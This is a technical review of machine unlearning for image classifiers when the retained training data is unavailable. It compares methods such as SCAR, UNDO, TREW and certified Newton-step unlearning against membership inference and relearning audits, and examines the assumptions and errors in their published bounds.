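A small change to SCAR's code would let it mask the forgotten class on its surrogate images. However, unlike SCAR's student, ISPF's students start from random weights. In the digit experiment, the researchers in effect masked all ten digits, and a student with the teacher's starting weights still learned them. Masking would probably reduce the leak in SCAR, but the remaining outputs could still pull the student's weights back towards the teacher's. Random-sample removal has no single output to mask.

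A more direct remedy would be to adapt Kitkana and Arora's intervention. Before each step, SCAR could remove the part of the distillation gradient that lowers the loss on the forget images. Kitkana and Arora point out that this requires labelled examples of what the student should not learn, which are often unavailable, but in standard SCAR the forget set provides them. The method would suit class removal better than random-sample removal, where the forget images come from every class, so removing that part of the gradient would also block much of the repair.

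### Cleaning the teacher first

The teacher can also unlearn before distillation. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. One experiment aimed to remove Korean from a 100-million-parameter model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean. Another aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

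The researchers trained two students to copy an ideal teacher that had never seen the unwanted material. One student started as the original model and the other from random weights. Both nearly matched the teacher's outputs. The researchers then trained all three models on the unwanted material for up to 500 steps. The student that started as the original model relearned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the teacher. A clean teacher is therefore not enough to prevent quick relearning if the student keeps the old weights, as SCAR's does.

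The next experiment replaced the ideal teacher with the original model after ordinary unlearning, and distilled it into a new network. For all three unlearning methods tested, the new network resisted relearning better than its teacher, in some cases nearly as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. The benefit was smaller when the teacher's unlearning was poor. The weakest arithmetic teacher kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the unwanted problems right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best.

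Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a compromise called UNDO, which only partly erases the old weights:

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old network to erase. The student then trains to copy the unlearned teacher. A larger α slows relearning but lengthens the repair. In the language test, α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation.

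The need for data is a bigger obstacle to retain-free unlearning. The researchers had to label less than 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, but they distilled on the original training data, most of which a company without a retain set wouldn't have. Distilling on little data gave weaker results. When they applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, they used only 0.015% as much data as its original training. The model became harder to retrain on hazardous knowledge, but its score on a general-knowledge exam fell by 4.88%, and UNDO no longer had a clear advantage over other robust methods.

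For image classifiers, surrogate photographs might replace the missing retain set. An engineer could run SCAR first, then use the resulting model to teach a new network on ImageNet photographs. Frank and Davis's results suggest that the new network would lose little accuracy on CIFAR-100, though they used 50,000 photographs instead of SCAR's 10,000. The second stage would also require training a network from scratch, and a classifier for birds or medical scans would probably lose far more accuracy.

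## Do stronger tests find traces of the forgotten data?

Bonato and colleagues checked SCAR with a membership inference attack. For random-sample removal, they ran the forget images and an equal number of test images through the unlearned network. They then trained a support vector machine classifier on 80% of the resulting lists of probabilities to tell the two groups apart. On the other 20%, it scored 49.8% for CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 50%. By this test, the network's outputs for the forget images look like its outputs for images it was never trained on.

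The test is weak because it applies one rule to all images. Suppose a network gives the label "bus" a probability of 98% for an ordinary photo of a bus, whether or not it trained on that photo. For an unusual photo of a bus, it gives 70% if it trained on the photo and 20% if it didn't. An output of 70% is strong evidence that the network trained on the unusual photo, but the test can't use that evidence because many images the network never trained on also get 70%.

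The classifier also receives the probabilities without the true labels, so it can't distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer. A simple rule that uses the labels does slightly better, revealing a tiny leak that the classifier missed. After SCAR, the network labelled 75.6% of the forget images and 73.2% of the test images correctly, so an attacker who guesses that every correctly labelled image was in the training set is right (75.6% + 26.8%)/2 = 51.2% of the time.

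For class removal, Bonato and colleagues tested whether an attack could tell training images of the removed class from test images of the same class. There were three training images for every test image, so always guessing "training" scores 75%. On CIFAR-100, the attack scored 75.6% after SCAR and 75.5% on the retrained model. But on CIFAR-10, it scored only 77.6% on the original model, so it barely detected memorisation even before unlearning and is poor evidence that SCAR removed it.

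The researchers also plotted feature vectors from several layers. After SCAR, images of the removed CIFAR-10 class were scattered among the other classes. The researchers concluded that SCAR destroys the information throughout the network, but retraining doesn't scatter a class in this way.

### Where a retrained network puts a missing class

In a similar plot by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network retrained without automobiles placed them in one tight group with the trucks. After SCAR, only some of the automobiles had moved towards similar classes. The researchers used this difference to build a test called the class membership inference attack.

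The attack uses simple classifiers like the one that recognised trucks from a network's truck score alone. The attacker first trains a few networks without the forgotten class and builds such a classifier for each remaining class. The class whose classifier accepts the most images of the forgotten class is its nearest neighbour. The attacker then builds a classifier for that neighbour from the unlearned network and compares its acceptance rate with the earlier one. A large gap suggests that the unlearned network once learned to tell the forgotten class from its neighbour.

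Averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the acceptance rate was 95.3% for retrained ResNet-18 networks, 84.8% after fine-tuning, 71.9% after SCAR and 10.2% after SCRUB. Scores closer to the retrained networks' 95.3% are better, so SCAR does fairly well, probably because its forgetting loss also targets the nearest wrong class. Its results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 16 points. On CIFAR-100, where the networks should classify beavers as shrews, the retrained networks scored 74.9%, fine-tuning 56.8% and SCAR 44.8%.

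Conventional tests miss most of these traces. SalUn, a method that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set, scored 96.3 on an ordinary membership test where the retrained model scored 100, but its acceptance rate was 9.6%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues write in a summary for the ICML conference that many methods "only create the appearance of forgetting".

The attack doesn't require the company's training data. In another version, the researchers trained the original model on half of CIFAR-10 and gave the attacker the other half, enough to train one comparison network. The acceptance rate for automobiles was 83.1% for that network, compared with 55.2% for the original model after SCAR and 9.4% after SCRUB. A successful attacker learns only that the model was once trained on the class. This matters little for automobiles, but in face recognition it could reveal that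 a particular person was in the system.

### Why rescaling the other probabilities misses the mark

DELETE sets the forgotten class's probability to zero and rescales the rest, which assumes that the other classes would keep their proportions if the forgotten class had never existed. But Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that networks retrained without automobiles gave trucks a much higher probability than the rescaling did. A likely reason is that the original model learned to lower the truck score on pictures of automobiles in order to separate the two classes, while the retrained networks did not.

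Their own method, TREW, corrects the rescaled probabilities p̃ with a tilt:

q(y) ∝ p̃(y) × exp(β s_y)

Here s_y measures how similar class y is to the forgotten class, and β sets the strength of the tilt. In the cat photograph example from the discussion of DELETE, the rescaled probabilities were 60% dog and 40% fox. If the similarities to cat are 0.12 for dog and 0.08 for fox, and β is 10, the tilt multiplies the odds of dog over fox by exp(0.4), or about 1.49. The target becomes 69% dog and 31% fox.

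| β | Acceptance rate for automobiles | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain rescaling) | 47.2% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 76.1% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 82.1% | 94.3% |
| 15 | 87.8% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 98.6% | 77.7% |
| Retrained model | 90.1% | 94.6% |

With plain rescaling, the network differs clearly from a retrained one, though their accuracy is almost the same. SCAR's 56.1% on the same class is somewhat better. The researchers didn't test DELETE or ISPF, but both use nearly the same target as the first row, so the attack would probably detect them too. RKLU, which evens out the remaining probabilities further, may do worse.

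### Comparing the same image across networks

U-LiRA avoids the main weakness of SCAR's test by judging each image separately. The attacker prepares two groups of comparison networks, called shadow models. The attacker trains one group on all the data and then applies the unlearning method to it, and trains the other group without the forget set. In the usual form of the attack, the attacker records each shadow model's confidence score for the image and fits a bell curve to each group's scores. The attacker then checks under which curve the score from the network under attack is more likely.

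Suppose the unlearned group averages −4 for an image and the retrained group −7, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of −4.5 is about twenty times as likely under the unlearned curve as under the retrained one. If unlearning were perfect, the curves would coincide and the attacker would guess correctly 50% of the time.

The table shows the results of both tests by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues for class removal with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The Learn to Unlearn method uses only the model and the forget images.

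| Method | Retain set? | Class attack: acceptance rate (retrained: 95.3%) | U-LiRA: attacker's accuracy (ideal: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREW | yes | 95.8% | 71.1% |
| Fine-tuning | yes | 84.8% | 72.6% |
| SCAR | no | 71.9% | 92.4% |
| Learn to Unlearn | no | 32.2% | 85.7% |
| Gradient ascent | no | 28.2% | 84.5% |
| L1-sparse | yes | 14.2% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | yes | 10.2% | 71.9% |

SCAR and SCRUB rank very differently in the two tests. SCAR is third best in the class attack and second worst in U-LiRA, while SCRUB is last in one and nearly first in the other.

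SCRUB scores well on U-LiRA even though its outputs are easy to tell from a retrained model's. An attacker who sees the output for one automobile and guesses "retrained" whenever the truck classifier accepts it would be right for 95.3% of the retrained outputs and 89.8% of SCRUB's, or about 93% overall. U-LiRA's attack reaches only 71.9%, so it must make poor use of the truck score. Against SCAR, the same attacker would be right only 62% of the time, so U-LiRA finds differences in SCAR's outputs that the class attack misses.

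The researchers used only three unlearned and three retrained shadow models for U-LiRA. With three values from a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. More shadow models would probably make the attack stronger, so the low scores don't show that a method removed all traces of the forgotten data. SCAR's 92.4% is stronger evidence that traces remain, because even a weak attack succeeded. However, it comes from one dataset and one network, with no measure of variation.

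U-LiRA measures whether an attacker can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. The attacker could detect the difference from general damage to the network as easily as from traces of the forget set, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone can recover the images. For random-sample removal, where traces of individual photographs matter most, SCAR's own pooled test is still the only one of these attacks that anyone has reported running on SCAR.

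### How quickly does the class come back?

Chundawat and colleagues defined the Anamnesis Index to compare how quickly unlearned and retrained models relearn the forgotten class:

AIN = (training steps the unlearned model needs) / (training steps the retrained model needs)

Both models train until their accuracy on the class is within a margin of the original model's (5% in the experiments). If the unlearned model needs 30 steps and the retrained model needs 100, the index is 0.3. A value near 1 is best. A value far above 1 may mean that unlearning changed the weights so much that the change is noticeable.

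GKT scored 0.81 on CIFAR-10 with AllCNN, 0.65 on MNIST and 0.37 on SVHN, although its accuracy on the forgotten class was zero in all three cases. In relearning results from Zhang and colleagues, ISPF scored about 0.28 on the same index, using CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18.

The index becomes unreliable when the retrained model learns very fast. On CIFAR-10, GKT scored 211 with LeNet and 212 with ResNet9, which Chundawat and colleagues attribute to the retrained model reaching the target after one epoch. The index can also make the opposite error, which is worse. Their noise-based method scored a perfect 1 on MNIST with LeNet despite causing almost no forgetting, presumably because both networks passed the target at the first check.

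### Relearning a class without any images

The Anamnesis Index uses real images of the forgotten class, and the network can learn something new from them. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) avoids this problem with its Source-Free Relearning Audit. The auditor has only the unlearned network and the name of the forgotten class, and retrains only the final layer.

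The auditor draws random feature vectors from a bell curve and passes them through the final layer, which assigns each one to a class. For every retained class, the auditor keeps the highest-confidence vectors with their labels and relabels the lowest-confidence vectors as the forgotten class. In one CIFAR-10 test, the researchers selected 500 of each kind from 500,000 candidates per class. After training the final layer on these vectors, the auditor measures its accuracy on real test images.

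Random vectors can bring back a class of photographs because the training adds roughly the average of the relabelled vectors to the forgotten class's weights. If that average is (1, 2) and real images of the class average (2, 1), the score for those images rises in proportion to 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. The random vectors don't have to resemble the photographs, as long as they point in a broadly similar direction and the photographs still lie close enough together for one set of weights to pick them out.

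The table gives ResNet-18's average accuracy after the audit on test images of the single forgotten class. Before the audit, these accuracies were all below 9%.

| Method | Retain set? | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | yes | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| DELETE | no | 95.2% | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| Learn to Unlearn | no | 58.9% | 77.7% | 38.0% |
| Gradient ascent | no | 56.8% | 64.9% | 33.6% |
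| Bad Teacher | yes | 96.2% | 97.1% | 44.2% |
| SalUn | yes | 80.9% | 35.7% | 22.8% |
| SCRUB | yes | 33.2% | 75.0% | 35.8% |
| Fine-tuning | yes | 32.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |

The first row is the control, a network that never saw the class. It reaches 33% to 47% accuracy because features learned from other classes already group the new images to some extent. Relearning is therefore a sign of incomplete forgetting only when accuracy exceeds the control's. On CIFAR-10, DELETE and Bad Teacher far exceed it, while SCRUB and fine-tuning don't.

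Dehghani and colleagues summarise each result in a Relearning Score, the harmonic mean of the rise in forget accuracy and 1 minus the loss of retain accuracy. On average, DELETE's forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by 0.952 and its retain accuracy falls from 95.0% to 90.8%. These averages give a score of about 0.96, while the retrained model's figures give about 0.49. The paper's tables report the most by which each method's score exceeds the retrained model's on any of the ten classes tested. On CIFAR-10, this is 0.77 for Bad Teacher and 0.75 for DELETE.

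By this measure, all ten methods in the paper exceed the control on all three datasets. But the measure takes the largest of ten noisy differences, which will usually be positive even when the average difference is zero. The averages in the table are a fairer measure, and on TinyImageNet most of them are at or below the control.

Models trained on TinyImageNet may still hold traces of the forgotten class. The paper also reports an older attack that uses five real images of that class. On TinyImageNet, the attack restored accuracy to 48.4% for DELETE and 86.2% for Bad Teacher, compared with 4.2% for the retrained model. On CIFAR-10, it restored accuracy to 75.9% for DELETE and 10.5% for the retrained model.

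Unlearning itself may produce some of what the audit recovers. Bad Teacher's untrained teacher gives all the forget images similar, low-confidence targets, and a plot of Bad Teacher's features shows these images in one compact cluster. The audit relabels low-confidence vectors as the forgotten class, which closely matches how Bad Teacher treats the forget images. Bad Teacher may therefore have marked these images instead of erasing them. Either way, someone with the weights can find the class again.

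Dehghani and colleagues didn't test SCAR, and they don't claim to recover training images. They consider their extension to several classes fragile. On CIFAR-100, the extension recovered nothing after DELETE had removed five classes and 16.5% after it had removed ten.

### Differences inside the network

In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) look for traces of individual records in the features. Most of their experiments use small networks and tables of data, such as incomes or medical records, from which they remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the rows at random. For each removed record, they measure the cosine similarity between its feature vectors in the unlearned network and a retrained one, then subtract the median similarity for retained records. A negative result means that the two networks' features are less similar for that record than for the median retained record.

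Bad Teacher passed the output tests at all three sizes. A membership attack stayed close to 50%, and the model kept its accuracy. But the gap in its features was negative and statistically significant at every size. Gradient ascent, fine-tuning, SCRUB and a method that combines ascent with retained data also passed the output tests. Their gaps were negative in all 12 combinations of method and size, and significant in 10.

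These gaps are small, between 0.001 and 0.005 on a scale where identical directions score 1. When the researchers used the mean instead of the median, only 3 of the 12 gaps remained significant and 5 changed sign. They also found no way to exploit the gaps from a classifier's outputs alone. Although RULER is good evidence that output tests can miss internal differences, it is only weak evidence that these particular differences endanger anyone.

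Its results on faces are more worrying. Cosma and Finke trained ResNet-18 to classify the gender of 158 people in 4,324 photographs, then removed all the pictures of some of them. A second measure ranks each removed picture's resemblance to its nearest retained picture against the resemblance among retained pictures. It should be about 0.5. It ranged from 0.73 to 0.94 before unlearning, and was still between 0.70 and 0.91 after gradient ascent or fine-tuning. SCRUB lowered it too far, to 0.24, in the smallest removal. No method brought it to the expected value, even though the network's task had nothing to do with identity.

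### Is the missing retain set to blame?

Methods that work without retained images mostly don't leave more traces of the forgotten data than methods that use them. An attacker using whichever of the two CIFAR-10 membership tests works better has a success rate of about 98% against L1-sparse and 93% against SCRUB, both of which train on retained images. The rate is lower against the retain-free methods, at 92% for SCAR, 86% for Learn to Unlearn and 84% for gradient ascent. Bad Teacher, the easiest method to reverse in the relearning audit, also uses retained images. In *RULER*, gradient ascent was statistically indistinguishable from the three methods that use retained images.

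Still, the best results all come from methods that use a retain set. The attacker's success rate was about 71% against TREW and 73% against fine-tuning, well below the rate for any retain-free method. In the relearning audit, fine-tuning also stayed near or below the retrained control on all three datasets, and no forget-only method in the table did. Training on retained images seems to let a network reorganise its features much as retraining would, as long as the forgetting step doesn't push the forget images somewhere unnatural.

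Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, argue that any approximate method inevitably leaves some trace. They changed forget images very slightly and looked for versions that the unlearned network still recognised but a retrained one did not. In a CIFAR-10 test, more than 7% of the forget images had this "residual knowledge". They also prove that an unlearned and a retrained model will probably disagree somewhere close to a given image, even if the two are statistically similar, but the proof assumes that the models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. Most possible inputs look like noise, so the theorem is weak evidence about photographs, and the measured 7% supports their argument better.

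Retain-free methods could remove at least one of these traces. TREW computes its similarities by comparing the final layer's weights for each class, which requires no images. DELETE could therefore tilt its targets the same way and stay retain-free. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested the tilt only together with training on retained images, so it is unclear how well it would work alone.

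## What can be guaranteed without the retain set?

SCAR comes with no proof that a model has forgotten anything. It is supported by accuracy measurements and membership attacks, but a stronger attack can overturn such evidence, as U-LiRA did. Certified unlearning proves a limit on how well any attack could tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, ICML 2025) gives the first certificate for an engineer who has surrogate data but no retain set. It lists SCAR among the methods without such a limit.

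### What a certificate limits

Certified methods add random noise to the weights, so unlearning can end in many different models, some more probable than others. The definition compares these probabilities with those for a retrained model that has received the same kind of noise. A method satisfies (ε, δ)-certified unlearning if, for every set T of possible models,

Pr(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model is in T) + δ

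and the same holds with the two models exchanged. Smaller values of ε and δ make the guarantee stronger. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an outcome that has a 10% probability after retraining can have at most a 27.2% probability after unlearning. Someone who receives one of the two models at random can guess which it is at most 73.1% of the time. U-LiRA's 92.4% success rate against SCAR would be impossible for a method with the same δ and an ε below about 2.5.

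The definition covers only forgetting, so accuracy needs a separate test. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 but make the model useless.

### One step with borrowed curvature

Basaran and colleagues start from the fact that when a model is fully trained, the gradient over the whole training set is zero. The gradient on the retained images is therefore the exact opposite of the gradient on the forget images, so an engineer can compute it without the retained images. The engineer still lacks the curvature on the retained images, which is how quickly that gradient changes as the weights change. For a model with many weights, the curvature is a matrix called the Hessian.

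Suppose a model has a single weight w. The total loss on the retained images is 4.5(w − 1)², and the loss on the one image to forget is 0.5(w − 6)². Training on all the images gives w = 1.5, while retraining without the forget image gives w = 1. At w = 1.5, the forget image's loss has gradient −4.5 and the retained loss has curvature 9. A Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature, gives 1.5 − 4.5/9 = 1, exactly the retrained weight. With an incorrect curvature estimate of 6, the step would give 0.75 instead.

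To estimate the curvature, Basaran and colleagues compute the average Hessian H_s on the surrogate images and subtract the forget images' share:

Ĥ = (nH_s − mH_u) / (n − m)

Here n is the number of original training images, m is the number to forget and H_u is their average Hessian. With g for the average gradient on the forget images and w* for the original weights, the Newton step is

ŵ = w* + (m / (n − m)) Ĥ⁻¹ g

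Finally, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, to hide whatever difference from the retrained model remains.

### How much noise?

The noise has to match the largest possible distance Δ between the weights after the Newton step and the retrained weights:

σ = (Δ/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Basaran and colleagues prove that this distance is at most

Δ = 2γLm² / (α³n₁²) + ‖g‖ × [m(n₁ − n₂)β + 2mn₂β·TV] / [(n₁α − mβ)(n₂α − mβ)]

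The training set has n₁ images and the surrogate set has n₂. The constants α and β are lower and upper limits on the loss's curvature, γ limits how fast the curvature can change, and L limits the slope. TV is the total variation distance between the two data distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same example.

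The first term is the error of a single Newton step with the right curvature, and it is zero if the loss is quadratic, as in the one-weight example. The second term is the extra error from borrowing the curvature. With 10,000 images in each set, 100 of them to forget, α = 0.1, and β, γ, L and the gradient norm ‖g‖ all equal to 1, the first term is 0.2 and the second is 2.47 × TV. The table gives the resulting noise at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, both for this case and for the same deletion from a set of a million images.

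| Distance (TV) | Noise σ, 10,000 images | Noise σ, 1,000,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 11.7 | 0.09 |

How much this noise harms the model depends on the size of the weights. A linear classifier with 512 features and ten classes has 5,120 weights, and with these constants the weight vector has a norm of at most L/α = 10. With 10,000 images, even perfect surrogates require noise with σ = 0.97, which has a norm of about 69 and would ruin the model. With a million images, the noise has a norm of about 0.007 at distance 0, which is harmless, but about 6 at distance 0.9.

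σ also grows with the number of images removed. Removing 500 of the 10,000 images instead of 100 raises σ at distance 0.1 from 2.2 to about 44. Removing 1,000, as in deleting one of ten equal classes, makes n₁α equal to mβ, which makes the bound infinite.

The formula also fails when the surrogate set is the larger one. With 20,000 surrogates at distance 0.1, it gives Δ = −0.15, but a limit on a distance cannot be negative. The proof assumes that n₁ is at least n₂ "without loss of generality", but the formula is not symmetric. Reversing the sizes in the proof gives 0.90, twice the value for equal sets. The value rises because the proof weights the surrogate curvature by n₂, whereas the published algorithm weights it by the size of the training set. For the published algorithm, the term with n₁ − n₂ drops out, and the equal-size formula applies for any number of surrogates. The proof also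 treats averages over finite sets of images as exact, so the bound omits the error from using a small surrogate set.

### Why distant images make poor certificates

Distillation can transfer most of a CIFAR-100 teacher's accuracy even with abstract graphics, but such images are close to the worst case for the certificate. If a classifier can tell which of two equally common sources an image came from 95% of the time, the distance between the sources is at least 0.9. A classifier could surely distinguish abstract graphics from photographs of animals and vehicles more than 95% of the time.

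Distillation only needs images that produce varied features, but the certificate uses the images to estimate a property of the missing data. An error in that estimate directly affects the weights.

However, the distance is a crude guide to this error. In a linear model with one feature x and a quadratic loss, each image contributes x² to the curvature. If every training image has x = 1 and every surrogate has x = −1, the distance is 1, its maximum, but the curvature is identical and the Newton step would be exact. Total variation covers the worst case, in which the images that differ also have the most different curvature. The bound is also looser than necessary. Because every image's curvature lies between α and β, the two average curvatures can differ by at most (β − α) × TV, rather than the 2β × TV that Basaran and colleagues use. In the example with 10,000 images, the tighter bound would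 lower σ at distance 0.9 from 11.7 to 5.8.

Photographs unlike the training data might therefore supply a usable curvature, but an engineer without that data couldn't prove it. The theorem also doesn't cover most of SCAR's surrogates, because it assumes that both sources can produce the same images and labels, and a photograph of a violin, for example, has no correct CIFAR-100 label.

### Conditions that practice doesn't meet

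The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which has a curvature of at least α in every direction and therefore a single lowest point. Linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights satisfy this on a bounded range of weights, but ordinary deep networks do not. The model must also be fully trained, so that the gradients on the retained and forget images cancel. In the one-weight example, if training had stopped at 1.4 instead of 1.5, they would not cancel, and the same step would end at 0.89.

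The engineer must also know the distance between the sources, which normally requires the missing data. Basaran and colleagues estimate it from the KL divergence, using the inequality

TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))

To estimate the KL divergence, they train a second classifier on the surrogate data and compare its probabilities with the original model's. They also generate images from the original model by Langevin dynamics and train a small network to measure how much these differ from the surrogate data. This last step estimates the divergence from below, since a better network could only raise the estimate, but a certificate needs an upper bound.

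On synthetic data, where the researchers could calculate the true divergence, the estimates were about right on average but varied a lot. In one setting the true Δ was 0.23, and the estimate was 0.21 with a margin of 0.12. An engineer who relied on an estimate at the low end of that margin, 0.09, would add less than half the required noise. Basaran and colleagues acknowledge that using estimated distances can weaken the guarantee.

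A subtler problem is that σ depends on the forget set's gradient. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) point out in *Less Noise, Same Certificate* that noise chosen by looking at the forget set does not establish the guarantee, because someone retraining without that set couldn't choose the same noise. Replacing ‖g‖ with its upper bound L would fix this, and in the worked example ‖g‖ equals L.

Even a sound proof describes exact numbers, while software stores rounded ones. In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a check on the finished model file just before release. Applying it to four published unlearning programs changed some decisions about whether to release a model.

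### Good accuracy with an empty certificate

Basaran and colleagues tested their method mainly on linear classifiers, using features from a ResNet-18. They divided each dataset into a source part and a surrogate part with different class proportions, then removed a random tenth of the source part. The table gives the results for the most uneven division.

| Method | CIFAR-10: test | forget | Stanford Dogs: test | forget | Caltech256: test | forget |
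|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 76.2% | 76.0% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 72.0% | 72.2% |
| Newton step, source statistics | 76.4% | 76.3% | 71.9% | 73.2% | 70.8% | 71.2% |
| Newton step, surrogate data | 76.1% | 75.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% |

Using borrowed curvature barely reduced accuracy here. The method also forgot the images in the forget set, about 85% of which the original model had labelled correctly on Stanford Dogs. These are very good results for random-sample removal, where methods that use only the forget set usually do badly.

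They are little evidence of how much a certificate would harm the model, though, because the experiments used δ = 1. No probability exceeds 1, so the inequality in the definition then holds for any two models, even if one is the original model, which has forgotten nothing. The experiments also used ε = 5,000 (printed as 5e³), although the noise formula, as Heinzler and colleagues state it, holds only for ε up to 1. For the same Δ, a certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 would require about 36,000 times as much noise.

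The constants are also a problem. Basaran and colleagues tuned them as settings and used α = 1.01 and β = 1, but α is the minimum curvature and can't exceed β, the maximum. With these values, the first term of the bound is 0.02 when a tenth of the data is forgotten, which matches the figure they report for the version with source statistics. With α = 0.1, it would be 20. They write that using noise that departs from the requirements doesn't affect the soundness of the theory. That is true, but the good accuracies come from the Newton step with almost no noise added.

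The surrogates were also much closer to the training data than SCAR's. In the main tests, they came from the same dataset and differed only in the mix of classes. The most distant pair was MNIST and USPS, two collections of handwritten digits, each used as the surrogate for the other. Test accuracy was 91.1% and 90.4%, within one percentage point of the version that used source statistics.

To reach beyond linear classifiers, the researchers used mixed-linear networks. These approximate a trained network's output by a straight-line extrapolation from its current weights:

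f(x) + ∇f(x)·w

The network f stays fixed, and training adjusts only the added weights w, which makes the loss convex again. After unlearning a random tenth of CIFAR-10, such a network had 85.2% accuracy on the test set and 86.8% on the forget images. After unlearning one class, its accuracy on that class was 5.1%, compared with 4.2% for the version with source statistics, and both kept about 93% accuracy on the retained images. Any proof covers only the added weights, so if the fixed network had also learned from the forget images, the method would not remove what it learned.

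### Estimating curvature from the forget set

Ahmed and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Basaran's, tried to do without surrogates. They nudge the weights of a linear classifier in hundreds of random directions and look for the matrix H that best explains how the retained loss changes. For a small nudge v, the change is approximately

½ vᵀHv − gᵀv

where g is now the total gradient on the forget images. Since the engineer can't measure the retained loss, the method substitutes the change in loss on the forget images and assumes that the two are close.

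Near the trained weights, the two changes usually have opposite signs because the gradients are opposite. In the one-weight example, moving from 1.5 to 1.6 raises the retained loss by 0.495 and lowers the forget loss by 0.445. For a quadratic loss, which Ahmed and colleagues used in their main tests, these errors cancel over many random nudges in both directions, and the best-fitting matrix approaches the forget set's Hessian. After rescaling for the number of images, this Hessian is a reasonable substitute when the forget images are a random sample, but a poor one when they all come from one class.

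The results only partly fit this account. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy matched retraining at 73% when 5% of the training images were forgotten. It was 70% against 72% for retraining when 10% were forgotten, and 59% against 73% when 15% were. With 10% forgotten, increasing the number of nudges from 250 to 1,000 raised accuracy from 57% to 72%. A symmetric matrix for 512 features has 131,328 independent entries, so even 1,000 measurements leave most of it undetermined. Still, gradient ascent and JiT reached only about 52% in the same test.

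The accompanying theorem bounds the gradient on the retained images after unlearning, which should be zero for a perfectly retrained model. It does not by itself give values of ε and δ, and it appears to be wrong as printed. The bound is proportional to γ, which is zero for a quadratic loss, so the theorem implies that any estimate of the curvature, however bad, would then produce perfect unlearning. But in the one-weight example, the wrong curvature of 6 led to a weight of 0.75, where the retained gradient is −2.25. Ahmed and colleagues adapted a result for the exact Hessian and left out the error from using a different Hessian.

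The researchers also argue that the estimate improves as the number of features d grows, because their limit on its error is 2e√d/(2 + d), where e is the largest difference between the two changes in loss. But they draw each coordinate of a nudge from a standard normal distribution, so nudges get longer as d grows, and e grows with them. If the true and estimated curvatures differ by the same amount in every direction, the limit doesn't shrink.

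### Can the forget set ever be enough?

Radić and colleagues start from the observation that the same model can require different results after the same deletion. This suggests a limit that no better estimate could overcome. For example, suppose a "model" stores only the median of its training data. The sets {1, 5, 6} and {4, 5, 6} both give 5, but after deleting the 6, the correct median is 3 for the first and 4.5 for the second. A method that has only the stored 5 and the deleted 6 can't be right for both.

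Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove a related result, that the order of training can affect the outcome of unlearning. They study models trained in stages, as language models are, and local unlearning methods, which use only gradients on the forget set. In their theorem, two linear models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders, end with slightly different weights, and then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. Each step multiplies the difference between the models, in the directions that the forget set covers, by more than 1. With a factor of 1.1, a difference of 0.01 grows to 1.17 after 50 steps. The two models' predictions therefore diverge exponentially, and after enough steps at most one of them can match a given retrained model.

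Experiments on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters showed the same dependence on training history. Yu and colleagues trained each model on the same four datasets, changing only when it learned to refuse unsafe requests, and then made it unlearn the refusals. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the model had learned refusals first and by 2.9 when it had learned them last. Models almost always forgot refusals most slowly when they had only just learned them. The effect of unlearning on accuracy at school mathematics also varied by more than 20% with the order of training.

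The theorem is a reason for caution about retain-free unlearning in image classifiers, but it doesn't prove that these methods can't match retraining. DELETE, RKLU and JiT are local in this sense, but the theorem covers gradient ascent on linear models, and DELETE's fixed target keeps its steps from growing. Most of the CIFAR experiments also trained on all the classes at once, not in stages. The theorem also assumes that both histories have the same retrained model as their target. If retraining followed each model's own order of stages, there would be two targets, and the growing difference alone wouldn't rule out reaching both.

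The theorem doesn't apply to SCAR because SCAR also uses gradients on surrogate images, but this doesn't guarantee that it matches retraining. Yu and colleagues say the theorem doesn't cover Basaran's method either, since it uses information about the distribution of the retained data. The strongly convex loss in Basaran's method also removes the dependence on history, because a fully trained model reaches the same minimum whatever the order of the data.

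### Saving the curvature before the data goes

An engineer who expects to lose the retain set could save the Hessian while the data is still available. *WIN-U* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) does this. It needs only second-order information from the original training and takes a single Newton-style step when a deletion request arrives.

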